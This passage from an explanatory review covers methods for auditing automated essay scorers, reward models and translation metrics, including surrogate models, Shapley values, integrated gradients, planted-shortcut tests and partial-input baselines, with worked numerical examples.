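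Even the forests imitated DeBERTa imperfectly. At a fidelity of 0.81, a forest's mark typically differs from DeBERTa's by 44% of the standard deviation of DeBERTa's marks, and at 0.95 it still differs by 22%.

### Shapley values with two features

Unlike a linear surrogate, a forest doesn't have one weight per feature, so Hemenway and Wolfe used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Most auditors use a version called SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP takes the difference between the prediction for one text and the average prediction, and divides it among the text's features.

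The calculation starts from the average prediction and reveals the features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change when its value becomes known. Because the credit can depend on the order, the method averages over all possible orders. If F is the set of all features and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

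where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i.

Suppose a surrogate uses only length and overlap, meaning the words that neighbouring sentences share. It gives short essays a 2 whatever their overlap. Long essays get a 3 with low overlap and a 5 with high overlap. If the four types are equally common, the average prediction is 3. For a long essay with high overlap, the calculation goes as follows:

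- With only its length known, the expected mark is the average of 3 and 5, which is 4.
- With only its overlap known, the expected mark is the average of 2 and 5, which is 3.5.
- With both known, the mark is 5.

If length comes first, it adds 1 and overlap then adds 1. If overlap comes first, it adds 0.5 and length then adds 1.5. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders, which is (1 + 1.5)/2 = 1.25 for length and (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 for overlap. These values add up to the 2-mark difference between the average and this essay's mark. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy.

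Auditors usually rank features for a whole collection by averaging each feature's absolute Shapley values across texts. In this example, the averages are 1 for length and 0.5 for overlap. They show how far each feature moves the surrogate's predictions but not in which direction.

For a linear surrogate with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by its difference from the average. A regression like the one for translation metrics can therefore also explain single scores, as *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out. The version of Shapley values that Hemenway and Wolfe used fills in unknown features with values from other responses, ignoring the known features, so correlated features can produce impossible combinations, as they do in ordinary permutation.

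### Cohesion mixed with length

A feature called cohesion strength had the highest importance for all six DeBERTa scorers. It combines the overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences, so its importance does not show which of the two matters, even though the name suggests that the scorers reward well-connected writing. If the two were simply multiplied, a response of 20 sentences with an overlap of 0.05 would get the same value as one of 5 sentences with an overlap of 0.20.

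Other leading features have the same problem. Response completeness is a sentence count capped at five, and cohesion efficiency mixes cohesion with length or development. The 61 features also include response length, so the credit for length is probably split among several of them. Cohesion strength could therefore top the table even if the scorer mostly rewards long responses.

Several vocabulary features also measure something simpler than their names suggest. The "average word frequency" feature is calculated from average word length, not word frequencies. A word counts as sophisticated if it is on a fixed list or has more than eight letters.

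Hemenway and Wolfe describe these measures as proxies and say that the importance of a composite refers only to the combination they constructed. It does not imply that DeBERTa computes anything similar. Shapley values show which features drive the surrogate's predictions, and they apply to DeBERTa only to the extent that the surrogate reproduces its marks.

The composites also complicate a comparison with the scoring rubrics. For each scorer, the researchers calculated what share of the total importance of the top 15 features came from those that matched the rubric. The share was 90% to 95% for Expression but 12% to 18% for Conventions. Much of this difference may come from how one researcher judged which features matched. Cohesion strength counted as a match for Expression, while broad measures of cohesion and completeness remained prominent for Conventions but did not match its rubric.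 The two traits shared 75% to 90% of their 20 most important features, so largely the same features could match one rubric much better than the other.

The Conventions result still matters, because a mark for grammar and punctuation should not depend mainly on how much a pupil writes. Hemenway and Wolfe offer three explanations, which they cannot distinguish between with their data. DeBERTa may really depend on broad qualities such as completeness, the matching may have missed legitimate links, or the grammar features may have been too crude. The last is quite plausible, since the grammar check covered only some patterns of subject–verb agreement, and a surrogate cannot give weight to errors that none of its features record.

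### When the surrogate is a poor imitation

A surrogate with low fidelity captures only a small part of what the metric does, even if its weights are precise and easy to read. The lowest R² for the Chinese–English translation metrics on the WMT data is 0.30. At that level, the surrogate's typical error is still 84% as large as it would be if the surrogate gave every text the average score.

Those weights can also change a great deal when the auditor adds a missing factor. Kaster and colleagues suspected that some metrics gave low scores even to good translations because the networks behind them represent different languages inconsistently. To account for this, they added the metric's own score for a Google translation of the same source to the regression. For XMoverScore, R² rose from 0.39 to 0.68, and the weight on meaning fell from 0.37 to 0.18. The weight on word overlap fell from 0.40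 to 0.18, so an auditor who ran only the first regression would have reported more than twice as much dependence on overlap.

The higher figure also needs caution, because the new factor is an output of the metric under audit and part of the improvement comes from using the metric to predict itself. The factor helps diagnose a fault in XMoverScore, but it does not identify a property of the text that the metric responds to.

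### The right marks from the wrong feature

High fidelity does not solve the problem of correlated features. Suppose a scorer's marks depend only on the quality of the argument, but correlate 0.9 with word count because better arguments take more words. A surrogate that uses only word count would have a fidelity of 0.81, equal to the lowest among Hemenway and Wolfe's forests. An audit of this surrogate would report that the scorer relies entirely on length. Yet if a pupil repeated the closing paragraph, only the surrogate's mark would rise.

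Conversely, an auditor who leaves out word count but includes response completeness and cohesion strength could get a surrogate that faithfully imitates a pure word counter without listing length as a feature.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved in *How do I fool you?* that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity even when it and the original model use entirely different features. In their proof, two features always have the same value. The model checks whether one is above zero and the surrogate checks whether the other is, so their answers always agree.

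They also showed how this could mislead people. They built a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail, then wrote three explanations of it. One named race and gender and had a fidelity of 98.9%. The two that left them out still reached 97.3% and 98.2%, because other features carried much of the same information. In an experiment with 41 law students, 9.1% of those who saw the actual model would have trusted it enough to use it, compared with 70% and 88% of those who saw the two explanations without race or gender. The groups had only about ten students each, but the difference is very large.

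*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined open language models as stand-ins for closed ones and found that models that made the same predictions did not necessarily rely on the same parts of the input. It recommends testing a surrogate on the specific claim an auditor wants to make. To test a claim that a scorer rewards length, for example, an auditor would change the length of some texts and compare how the scorer's marks and the surrogate's marks change.

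### Faithful on ordinary texts only

Auditors normally measure fidelity on texts similar to the surrogate's training texts. Hemenway and Wolfe, for example, held back a random fifth of the same pupils' responses. This doesn't show whether the surrogate would still match the scorer on padded or otherwise unusual essays, where a shortcut would do the most damage.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small language models trained to match opening and closing brackets. They simplified part of each model, for instance by cutting the vectors that direct its attention down to a few dimensions. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified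 model's predictions differed considerably from it. Another simplification stayed faithful on new patterns but slightly outperformed the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. A surrogate can therefore make the original model look worse or better than it is.

Their surrogates kept most of the original network. A random forest trained on 61 features shares nothing with DeBERTa except the marks it is trained to reproduce, so there is even less reason to expect the two to agree on unfamiliar texts. A forest also only averages marks from its training data, so once an essay is longer than every training essay, adding more words has no further effect through the word-count feature. A forest would therefore be a poor guide to how a neural scorer treats something like the essay that repeated its paragraphs 37 times, even if it matched the scorer closely on normal essays.

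### The minimum comparison

A fidelity figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Auditors should at least report the fidelity of a surrogate that uses only length, tested on the same texts. Hemenway and Wolfe did not report this baseline, but the results for Gao and colleagues' markers of spoken English show how high it can be. Squaring their Spearman correlations gives the R² of a linear surrogate that predicts the ranks of the marks from the ranks of a single feature.

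| Marks to imitate | Word count only | Distinct words only |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Human | 0.43 | 0.46 |

A surrogate that only counts distinct words would reproduce 83% of the variation in ModernBERT's ranking. This figure is not directly comparable with the DeBERTa study's because the tests differ, but it shows that a surrogate can exceed 0.8 fidelity without a rich description of the text. If the full forest reached 0.81 and a length-only surrogate of DeBERTa reached 0.80, the other features would have added almost nothing, and their order in an importance table would hardly matter. The forest would have captured much more than length if the length-only surrogate reached 0.40.

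A faithful surrogate can miss what makes a scorer good. In the same example, ModernBERT's marks follow the human marks more closely than the number of distinct words does. The surrogate that counts distinct words captures none of this advantage, despite its fidelity of 0.83. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports the same problem in neural networks for other prediction tasks, where some high-fidelity surrogates predicted the real outcomes less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. Auditors can check for this by comparing the surrogate's marks with the human marks as well as with the scorer's.

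It is also essential to compare the scorer's surrogate with one trained to predict the human marks from the same features and texts. The human-mark surrogate will usually have a lower R² even if the scorer is sound, because human marks are noisy. The earlier formula accounts for nearly all of the table's gap between 0.43 and 0.76 for word count. It is therefore better to compare the two surrogates' predictions, for instance how the predicted marks change as length increases and the other features stay the same.

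If the scorer predicts the average human mark exactly, these predictions should match apart from sampling error, like the regression coefficients for the undergraduate assignments. A difference between the surrogates is evidence that the scorer's marks differ from the raters' in a way that varies with those features, though the feature responsible could be a proxy for something else.

This comparison would also help with the puzzle about Conventions. If cohesion strength had the same effect in a surrogate of the human Conventions marks, DeBERTa would probably have learned the pattern from its raters, who may let a full, well-connected response influence their marks for grammar. If the effect were much weaker in the human marks, the scorer itself would be the more likely source.

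## Testing audit methods on planted shortcuts

A surrogate model explains a scorer through features that an auditor chose in advance, whereas attribution methods divide a score among the words of the text. In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) applied one of these methods, integrated gradients, to three neural scorers trained on the ASAP essays. They concluded that the scorers behave like bag-of-words models, which respond to particular words and take little account of order or context.

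Nobody knows which words a neural scorer relies on, so an auditor usually has nothing to check the attributions against. One solution is to train a model on data with a planted cue, confirm that the model uses it, and see whether the audit finds it.

### Integrated gradients on essay scorers

Integrated gradients compares a text with a baseline that should earn no marks. Singla and colleagues used an empty input in which every number is zero. The method moves from the baseline to the essay in small steps and measures at each step how fast the mark changes as each input changes. If F is the scorer, x the essay and b the baseline, then

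attribution of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the path from b to x

Each word enters the network as a list of numbers, so a word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of those numbers. The attributions of all the inputs add up to the difference between the essay's mark and the baseline's mark.

Suppose a scorer's mark depends only on whether an essay contains the words "evidence" and "therefore". Let a and c be 1 when the first and second word are present and 0 otherwise, and let the mark be 2a + 4ac. An essay with both words gets 6. At a fraction t of the way along the straight path from a = c = 0 to a = c = 1, both inputs equal t, so the gradient is 2 + 4t for "evidence" and 4t for "therefore". Averaging these along the path gives attributions of 4 and 2. Deleting "evidence" would lower the mark by 6, and deleting "therefore" would lower it by 4, so an attribution,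 which is a share of the mark, can differ from the effect of an edit.

Singla and colleagues tested three scorers on about 100 essays per prompt, many of which they edited. The scorers were SkipFlow (a recurrent network), a memory network that compares each essay with stored examples, and a scorer built on BERT. Shuffling the sentences changed the marks by 10% for SkipFlow, 2% for the memory network and 3% for BERT. When the team deleted a quarter of the words, starting with those of lowest attribution, BERT kept at least 95% of its original QWK. Deleting 40% changed the memory network's marks by less than 1%. Adding just "loyalty gratitude friendship" to essays on one prompt raised every SkipFlow mark, by half the scale on average.

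The shuffled essays and the added words test the scorers directly, so they support the bag-of-words conclusion even if integrated gradients is unreliable. The deletions give integrated gradients some support, because an earlier study that deleted a similar share of words lowered the memory network's marks by 20%. But the team's formula orders words by signed attribution. If they deleted words in that order, they first removed the words that seemed to lower the mark, which could have offset the marks lost by shortening the essay.

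Other findings rest on the attributions alone, so each could be a fact about the scorer or a product of the attribution method. SkipFlow seemed to ignore everything after the first 30% of an essay. Rare words such as "legerdemain" had negative attributions, which Singla and colleagues took as evidence against Perelman's claim that obscure vocabulary earns marks. BERT's attributions fell mostly on the markers it adds at the start and end of a text.

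### Planting a cue

The main test of such methods comes from Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. It has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single word that decides the label.
2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert the cue and set their labels by the shortcut. Mix them with the original data.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
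4. Test both on new texts that all contain the cue. The first model should be right nearly every time, and the second should do no better than chance.
5. Have each attribution method rank the words of these texts by importance.
6. Count how often the planted words come first.

Bastings and colleagues planted three types of shortcut, using nonsense words that did not occur in the original data, so the words had no other meaning. In the single-token type, the presence of one token decided the label. In the token-in-context type, a token decided the label only if another particular token was also present. In the ordered-pair type, the label depended on which of two tokens came first.

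Filippova and Ebert (2022), in a summary also titled *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, give the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie". This review gets label 0 because "zeroa" comes before "onea", regardless of its sentiment. Some training reviews contained only one of the two nonsense words and kept their original labels, to stop the model from relying on either word alone.

The team planted each cue in three datasets: short film reviews of about 20 tokens (SST2), film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments, of which 9% were toxic. They trained BERT and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on each version. Accuracy on the texts with cues was always at least 99.7%.

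That check is strong for single tokens but incomplete for the other two types. Every text in the ordered-pair test contained both nonsense words, so a model that relied only on which one came first would have passed, even if it didn't require the second to be present. Similarly, a model could have ignored the context token. The training data should have discouraged both behaviors, but deleting one token of each pair and running the model again would have tested for them directly.

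### Scores by method

The main score is precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method puts at the top of its ranking. With k planted tokens in each text,

precision = average of (planted tokens among the top k) / k

For a pair, k is 2, so a method that always finds one token and misses the other scores 0.5. Bastings and colleagues also reported the mean rank, which is how far down the list an auditor must read to find every planted token.

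They compared four methods, each in several versions. The gradient norm measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the numbers that represent a word, regardless of direction. Gradient times input multiplies those responses by the numbers themselves, so a word can get a negative value. LIME hides random sets of words in a single text and fits a linear model to the original model's outputs. For the fourth method, integrated gradients, the baseline replaced each word with a mask token for BERT and an unknown-word token for the LSTM. The table shows precision on the long film reviews, which are closest in length to essays.

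| Method | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The gradient norm was the best method for BERT, but on the LSTM it usually found only one token of a pair. Integrated gradients and LIME did better on those pairs. Testing only single tokens on the LSTM would have shown no difference between the methods.

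Filippova and Ebert describe single-token shortcuts as easy for these methods, and most of the results support this. But gradient times input scored only 0.29 on BERT with the short reviews, and the gradient norm scored 0.37 on the LSTM with the Wikipedia comments.

Small technical choices mattered as much as the choice of method. A gradient is a list of numbers, which an auditor has to turn into one value per word. Taking the norm gave a precision of 0.99 for single tokens in long reviews with BERT, while the average gave about 0.4. One likely reason is that positive and negative numbers cancel in an average. A word with the values 3 and −3 has an average of 0 but a norm of 4.2.

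The choice of baseline for integrated gradients had a similar effect. With an all-zero baseline, the precision for single tokens in the same reviews fell from 0.99 to 0.59, and on the short reviews it was 0.29. Singla and colleagues also used an all-zero baseline for their BERT scorer. Their model predicted marks instead of yes-or-no labels, so the result may not carry over exactly, but it is a good reason to distrust their word-level findings for BERT. The LSTM results give less reason to doubt their audit of SkipFlow, because an all-zero baseline worked about as well as the alternative for LSTMs.

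The baseline may also explain why BERT's attributions fell on its start and end markers. Bastings and colleagues kept such markers unchanged in their mask baseline, which makes xᵢ − bᵢ in the formula zero for each marker, so its attribution must be zero too. The markers could receive most of the attribution under one baseline and none under the other, even if the scorer stayed the same.

These experiments are several years old, and both models are tiny compared with current language-model judges. The ranking of the methods is therefore a poor guide to which would work best on one. An auditor would have to repeat the test on the type of model being audited.

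### Random rankings and simple counts

A precision of 0.5 can be good or bad, depending on what a much cheaper method would achieve. The simplest baseline is a random ranking. For a text of n words with k planted tokens, its expected precision is k/n, and the average depth at which it has found them all is

expected rank of the last planted token = k(n + 1)/(k + 1)

For a text of 240 words, this gives about 120 for a single token and 161 for a pair. Bastings and colleagues measured almost exactly these values for random rankings with the LSTM on the long reviews. The random rankings had a precision of 0.01 or less, so every method in the table beat chance on precision.

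By mean rank, gradient times input did worse than chance on the LSTM's long reviews. Finding both tokens of the in-context cue took the top 212 words of its ranking on average, compared with 161 for a random ranking. Its precision was still well above chance because it often ranked one planted token at the top, but it must have ranked the other far down the list. A method that allows negative values can rank an important token this low because it places a strong negative influence below no influence.

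The second baseline is to count words in the training data. An odds ratio compares the odds of a label in texts with a word and texts without it:

odds ratio = [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the share of texts containing the word that have the label, and p₀ is the same share among texts without the word. A ratio of 1 means the word carries no information about the label. The planted single token would stand out immediately, because every synthetic text containing it has the same label. An auditor with access to the training data could find it without an attribution method.

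A shortcut that depends on the order of two tokens is harder to find by counting words. Each token occurs about equally often with each label, so its odds ratio is near 1, like that of "delicious" in Eisenstein's restaurant reviews. Counting ordered pairs of words would reveal the shortcut, but only if the auditor thought to look for one. Attribution could help more here, but integrated gradients and LIME lost much of their precision on this kind of shortcut when applied to BERT.

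Raw correlation is the equivalent baseline for audits of named features. If permutation importance or Shapley values rank an essay scorer's features in the same order as their correlations with its marks, these methods have added little to the ranking. Correlations and counts are so easy to compute that every audit should report them.

### Attributions no better than chance

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), by Sara Hooker and colleagues, proposes a check called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", that does not need a planted cue. An auditor deletes the parts of every training and test example that a method ranks highest, trains a new model, and measures how much accuracy drops. If the ranking is good, accuracy should drop more than it does after random deletion. For image classifiers, several popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better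 than random. Bastings and colleagues cite a later study that applied the same idea to text and found no single best method.

ROAR tests a ranking of pixels or words by removing the top-ranked ones and retraining the model. A correct ranking can look useless if the remaining pixels or words carry the same information, because the retrained model may then perform about as well as before. A planted cue avoids this problem because no other word in the text carries the same information.

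Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that, for flexible enough classes of model, any attribution method that is complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether a small change in a feature would raise or lower the output. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output, and linear if its attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

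The attribution given to length does not tell an auditor whether padding an essay would raise its mark. Suppose two scorers use only word count. Scorer R gives one mark for every 100 words. Scorer S gives two marks for every 100 words up to 300, then takes away two for every further 100. Both give an empty essay 0 and a 400-word essay 4. Since length is the only feature, a complete attribution method that uses the empty essay as its baseline must give length an attribution of 4 for both scorers. But if a student adds 50 words to the 400-word essay, the mark rises to 4.5 from Scorer R and falls to 3 from Scorer S.

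The theorems describe what can happen when an auditor assumes almost nothing about the model. They do not imply that attributions usually fail on trained networks, and the results for planted tokens show that attributions often succeed. Finding a word that matters is also easier than predicting the effect of an edit. For such predictions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and running the model on suitable inputs. In the example, two extra runs with 450-word essays would be enough.

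### Planted artefacts in a study of preferences

Planting shortcuts has since become a way to check a whole set of audits at once. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how well models predict human choices, such as upvotes for jokes and the acceptance of academic papers. It compared models trained on full texts with models given only the results of programs and written criteria. The full-text models usually predicted better. They may have learned something about quality that is hard to put into words, or they may have found shortcuts.

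To rule out shortcuts, the team scrambled the text and checked whether the model could still predict the outcome. They also searched the most predictive n-grams, or short sequences of words, for obvious artefacts. In other tests, they compared texts that shared a suspected feature, such as genre. Finally, they used a language model to judge whether each remaining feature was spurious.

The team then planted artefacts to see whether the tests would find them. In one case, they added a footnote mark to the end of 55% of the successful jokes and 15% of the others. This is more realistic than a token that always determines the label, but it is still a strong cue. By the earlier formula, its odds ratio is (0.55/0.45)/(0.15/0.85), or about 6.9. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random successful joke above a random unsuccessful one, with ties counting half. Using the mark alone as the score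 would give an AUC of 0.5 + (0.55 − 0.15)/2 = 0.70.

Spangher and colleagues report detecting the planted artefacts with 100% accuracy. Some of the tests could still miss other kinds of cues. Scrambling is supposed to destroy meaning and leave shortcuts intact, but it would also destroy a cue that depends on position, such as the ordered pair of nonsense words. A list of the most predictive n-grams can easily leave out a very rare phrase, because the phrase barely affects average accuracy even if it determines the prediction wherever it appears.

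The study also checked its language-model graders with questions whose answers were known, such as how many question marks a sentence contained. The graders answered these alongside criteria that are difficult to verify. If they got the known-answer questions wrong, the team repeated the scoring for the whole batch. This catches careless grading, but a model that counts question marks correctly may still judge elegance badly.

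### From candidate cues to edited texts

A planted cue can show that an audit works, but an auditor of a real evaluator still has to find cues that nobody planted. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this search and followed it with experiments on the model. Their procedure has three main stages before any attempt at repair:

1. GPT-4o reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
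2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that predict a label, and a second test on separate data checks the result.
3. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. A second language model checks the label, and the target model then processes both versions.

They tried this on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure found shortcuts that researchers already knew about, such as treating a negation word as a sign of contradiction. The table shows four of the ten patterns. The fourth column gives the average change, in percentage points, in the probability of the associated label when the pattern is removed.

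| Pattern | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over half the words shared | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in second sentence | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There" or "is" in first, "no" or "none" in second | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every" in first, "never" or "no" in second | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

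Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a closely related model. Both models learned from the same data, so the odds ratios could not have predicted the difference. This is a good reason to test the model itself.

They also point out that neither model appeared to use the pattern with the highest odds ratio. That example is much weaker because the test had only 27 pairs and, by their own calculation, a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. The estimated change of 7.4 points is larger than the change for a pattern they confirmed in BERT, so the result leaves open whether the models use this one.

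The edits also have limits. A reviewer checked 100 of them and found that 94 had kept the correct label. When a text contained several patterns, the procedure usually removed them together, so the measured change is an upper bound on what any one pattern contributes. Rewriting a sentence can also unintentionally change other properties.

On film reviews, the procedure found words such as "excellent" and "terrible" that predicted the label very well, but removing them changed BERT's predictions by less than one percentage point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava call these words unused and take this as proof that the causal test filters out harmless correlations. But each edited review still had to express the same sentiment, so other words carried the same information. A model can use a cue and still give the same answer without it, as with the essay that passes on either word count or distinct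 words.

They also compared UNMASK, their search method, with simpler ones on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. Each method supplied patterns for retraining BERT, and the measure was BERT's lowest accuracy on any group of comments about a particular identity, such as toxic comments that mention Muslims. This was 59.0% before retraining. Single words chosen for their association with a label raised it to 64.8%, or 68.2% after the statistical tests, and UNMASK raised it to 71.8%. With another retraining method, the single words did better, at 69.3% against 66.0% for UNMASK. UNMASK, which takes more computation, therefore has an advantage in some uses, but simple counts remain competitive.

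The last analysis, of the reward model benchmark RewardBench2, comes closest to evaluators of text quality. The benchmark pairs each prompt with preferred and rejected responses. In its Focus section, responses of more than 300 words had 6.4 times the odds of being rejected. In its Factuality section, responses with section headings had 2.8 times the odds of being preferred. About 47% of the responses with headings were preferred, and the odds ratio implies about 24% for those without.

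Ravuru and Srivastava describe such findings as known reward-model biases, but they did not test any reward model in this analysis. The odds ratios show what predicts the benchmark's labels, which is the first of Demirkiran and Ernstberger's three levels of evidence. A reward model that favoured long answers would tend to lose accuracy on the Focus section, where long answers are usually the wrong choice. To learn whether a particular reward model favours headings, an auditor would have to add or remove headings and rescore the responses.

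### How natural shortcuts differ

Planted cues are convenient because they are artificial. Bastings and colleagues chose words with no other use, made them fully determine the label, and trained models until the models followed the rule almost perfectly. Natural cues are usually weaker. In MNLI, the patterns with odds ratios above 5 each appeared in fewer than 7% of the pairs with the associated label, while the more common patterns had ratios of about 3. The footnote mark in the jokes, however, was both strong and common. An audit that misses an easy planted cue has clearly failed, but finding such a cue is only weak evidence that the audit would find a fainter one.

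Natural shortcuts can also be spread over many features. Spangher and colleagues identified 70 spurious features in a task that involved predicting upvotes for short stories. Correcting for all of them lowered the full-text model's AUC from 0.79 to about 0.74. A single footnote mark would have given an AUC of 0.70 by itself. An audit could easily find the mark and still miss most of the 70 features, or list them without showing their combined effect.

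The hardest difference between planted and natural shortcuts to address is that natural ones overlap with quality. A planted nonsense word can never make a review more positive, so a model's reliance on it is always a fault. But in the Safety section of RewardBench2, refusal phrases strongly predict the preferred response when a prompt asks for personal information. Refusing is often the right answer there, so a reward model that rewards those phrases might be judging the response correctly or only reacting to its wording. Essay length raises the same problem, and tests with planted tokens cannot resolve it.

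Bastings and colleagues limit their protocol to shortcuts that an auditor could sensibly highlight in a text, which rules out length. A better test for essay scoring would plant a small bonus in the training marks, such as half a mark for every extra 100 words. Developers could train one scorer with the bonus and one without it, then lengthen the same essays and score them with both to confirm that the first had learned the bonus. A good audit should find that the first scorer depends more on length, and by roughly the right amount. The test would also show how small a bonus an audit can detect, but not how much of the second scorer's reliance on length was justified.

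## Translation metrics that see only half the input

Auditors can also look for shortcuts without planting any, by hiding part of what a task requires and checking whether a model can still do it. Quality estimation, the task of scoring a machine translation without a human reference translation, suits this test because its input has two halves, the source sentence and its translation. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *MLQE-PE*, give several uses for quality estimation, such as deciding whether a translation can go straight to a reader or needs an editor first.

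Translation researchers separate fluency, or how natural a translation sounds, from adequacy, or how well it preserves the meaning of the source. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, point out that a reader can judge fluency largely from the translation alone, but adequacy is a relation between two texts. In an example from Fomicheva and colleagues, an English sentence describes a man in a cage who enjoys rubbing the rusted bars. The Chinese translation rendered "rusted bars" as "rusted pub", and human raters gave it 33 out of 100. A careful reader might suspect this mistake without the source, since pubs don't rust. If the translation had used "rusted lock" instead, the reader would have needed the source to find the error. A model without access to the source therefore cannot judge adequacy, and if it predicts human scores well, it must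 be using other cues.

### Predicting scores from one side

A partial-input baseline tests for such cues in four steps, which Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training examples.
4. Test it on the reduced test examples.

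Pretrained language models dominated the 2019 quality estimation contest at WMT. A year later, Sun, Guzmán and Specia argued in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?* that the datasets made these models look better than they were. *Pushing the Right Buttons* (2021) summarises their findings. Most translations in the datasets had good scores, and certain words tended to appear in sentences with high or low scores. Models that received only the source or only the translation could still do very well. Sun and colleagues suspected that models given both also failed to capture adequacy, and the later study found that such models missed certain errors of meaning.

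All three researchers then helped to build MLQE-PE, a dataset with eleven language pairs and up to 10,000 translations for each. At least three professional translators rated most of the translations from 0 to 100. For German and Chinese, the team favoured source sentences unlike the translation system's training data, to get more poor translations. This only partly worked, as the average English–German rating in one test set was still 82.6, with little variation, compared with 36.5 for Nepali–English.

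Behnke, Fomicheva and Specia (2022), in *Bias Mitigation in Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, looked for the same weakness in the new data. They trained MonoTransQuest, a leading quality estimation model, on sources and translations together, then hid one half during testing. A partial-input baseline, by contrast, is trained and tested on only one half. The table shows the Pearson correlation between the model's scores and two human measures, the rating and the edit rate (how much an editor had to correct).

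| Language pair and measure | Source and translation | Translation only |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, rating | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| English–German, edit rate | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| English–Chinese, rating | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| English–Chinese, edit rate | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Hiding the source hardly mattered for these two pairs. For Romanian–English, the full model reached 0.85 on the ratings and did clearly worse when either the source or the translation was hidden. Behnke and colleagues attribute this to the many Romanian–English translations that are fluent but plainly wrong, which no model can detect from only one of the two texts. German translations contain fewer errors of meaning, so most of the differences between their scores probably come from features visible in the translation alone.

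The human raters were also partly responsible. One of the researchers, a native speaker of German, found that 145 of the 1,000 translations in the English–German test set were fluent but had the wrong meaning. Raters were supposed to rate such translations below 70, but they rated more than half of them higher. A model that predicted these ratings perfectly would therefore overrate fluent mistranslations too.

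A model that predicts translation quality from the source alone may be detecting how hard the source is to translate. About a quarter of the Russian sentences in MLQE-PE came from a collection of quotations, mainly proverbs, and the rest came from Reddit. Translations of the quotations had an average rating of 41, compared with about 76 for the Reddit sentences. A model could predict a low score just by recognising a proverb, and it would usually be right because proverbs are hard to translate. *PreQuEL* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2022) made predicting translation quality from the source a separate task, so that users could avoid wasting resources on sentences that a system would translate badly.

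A metric that sees only the source gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. The 2024 WMT contest included "sentinel" metrics, trained on human scores but shown only the source, only the reference or only the translation. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) ranked the contest's metrics by four measures of agreement with human judgements. The source-only sentinel came 25th on three measures but 13th on the fourth, and the translation-only sentinel ranked between 6th and 16th. A partial-input baseline's apparent performance thus depends heavily on whether the measure gives credit for recognising difficult sentences.

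### A penalty for length

Length is visible in both halves of the input. A length-only baseline does well on essays because longer essays tend to get higher marks, but quality estimation metrics tend to lower their scores as the text gets longer. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, define length bias as the difference between a metric's expected score at a given length and the true quality:

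Bias(l) = E[θ̂(x, y) | length = l] − θ

Here x is the source, y is the translation, θ̂ is the metric's score, and θ is the true quality as judged by human assessors. A negative value means that the metric underrates texts of length l. An unbiased metric should give texts of the same true quality the same average score at every length.

To build such groups, the team used WMT24++, a collection of professional translations revised by other professionals. From each document they took the first segment, of one or two sentences, then the first two segments together, and so on up to five. They treated the revised versions as error-free, so each longer passage should add only correct text. They did this for translations from English into ten languages: German, Chinese, Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean, Hindi, Arabic, Russian and Portuguese.

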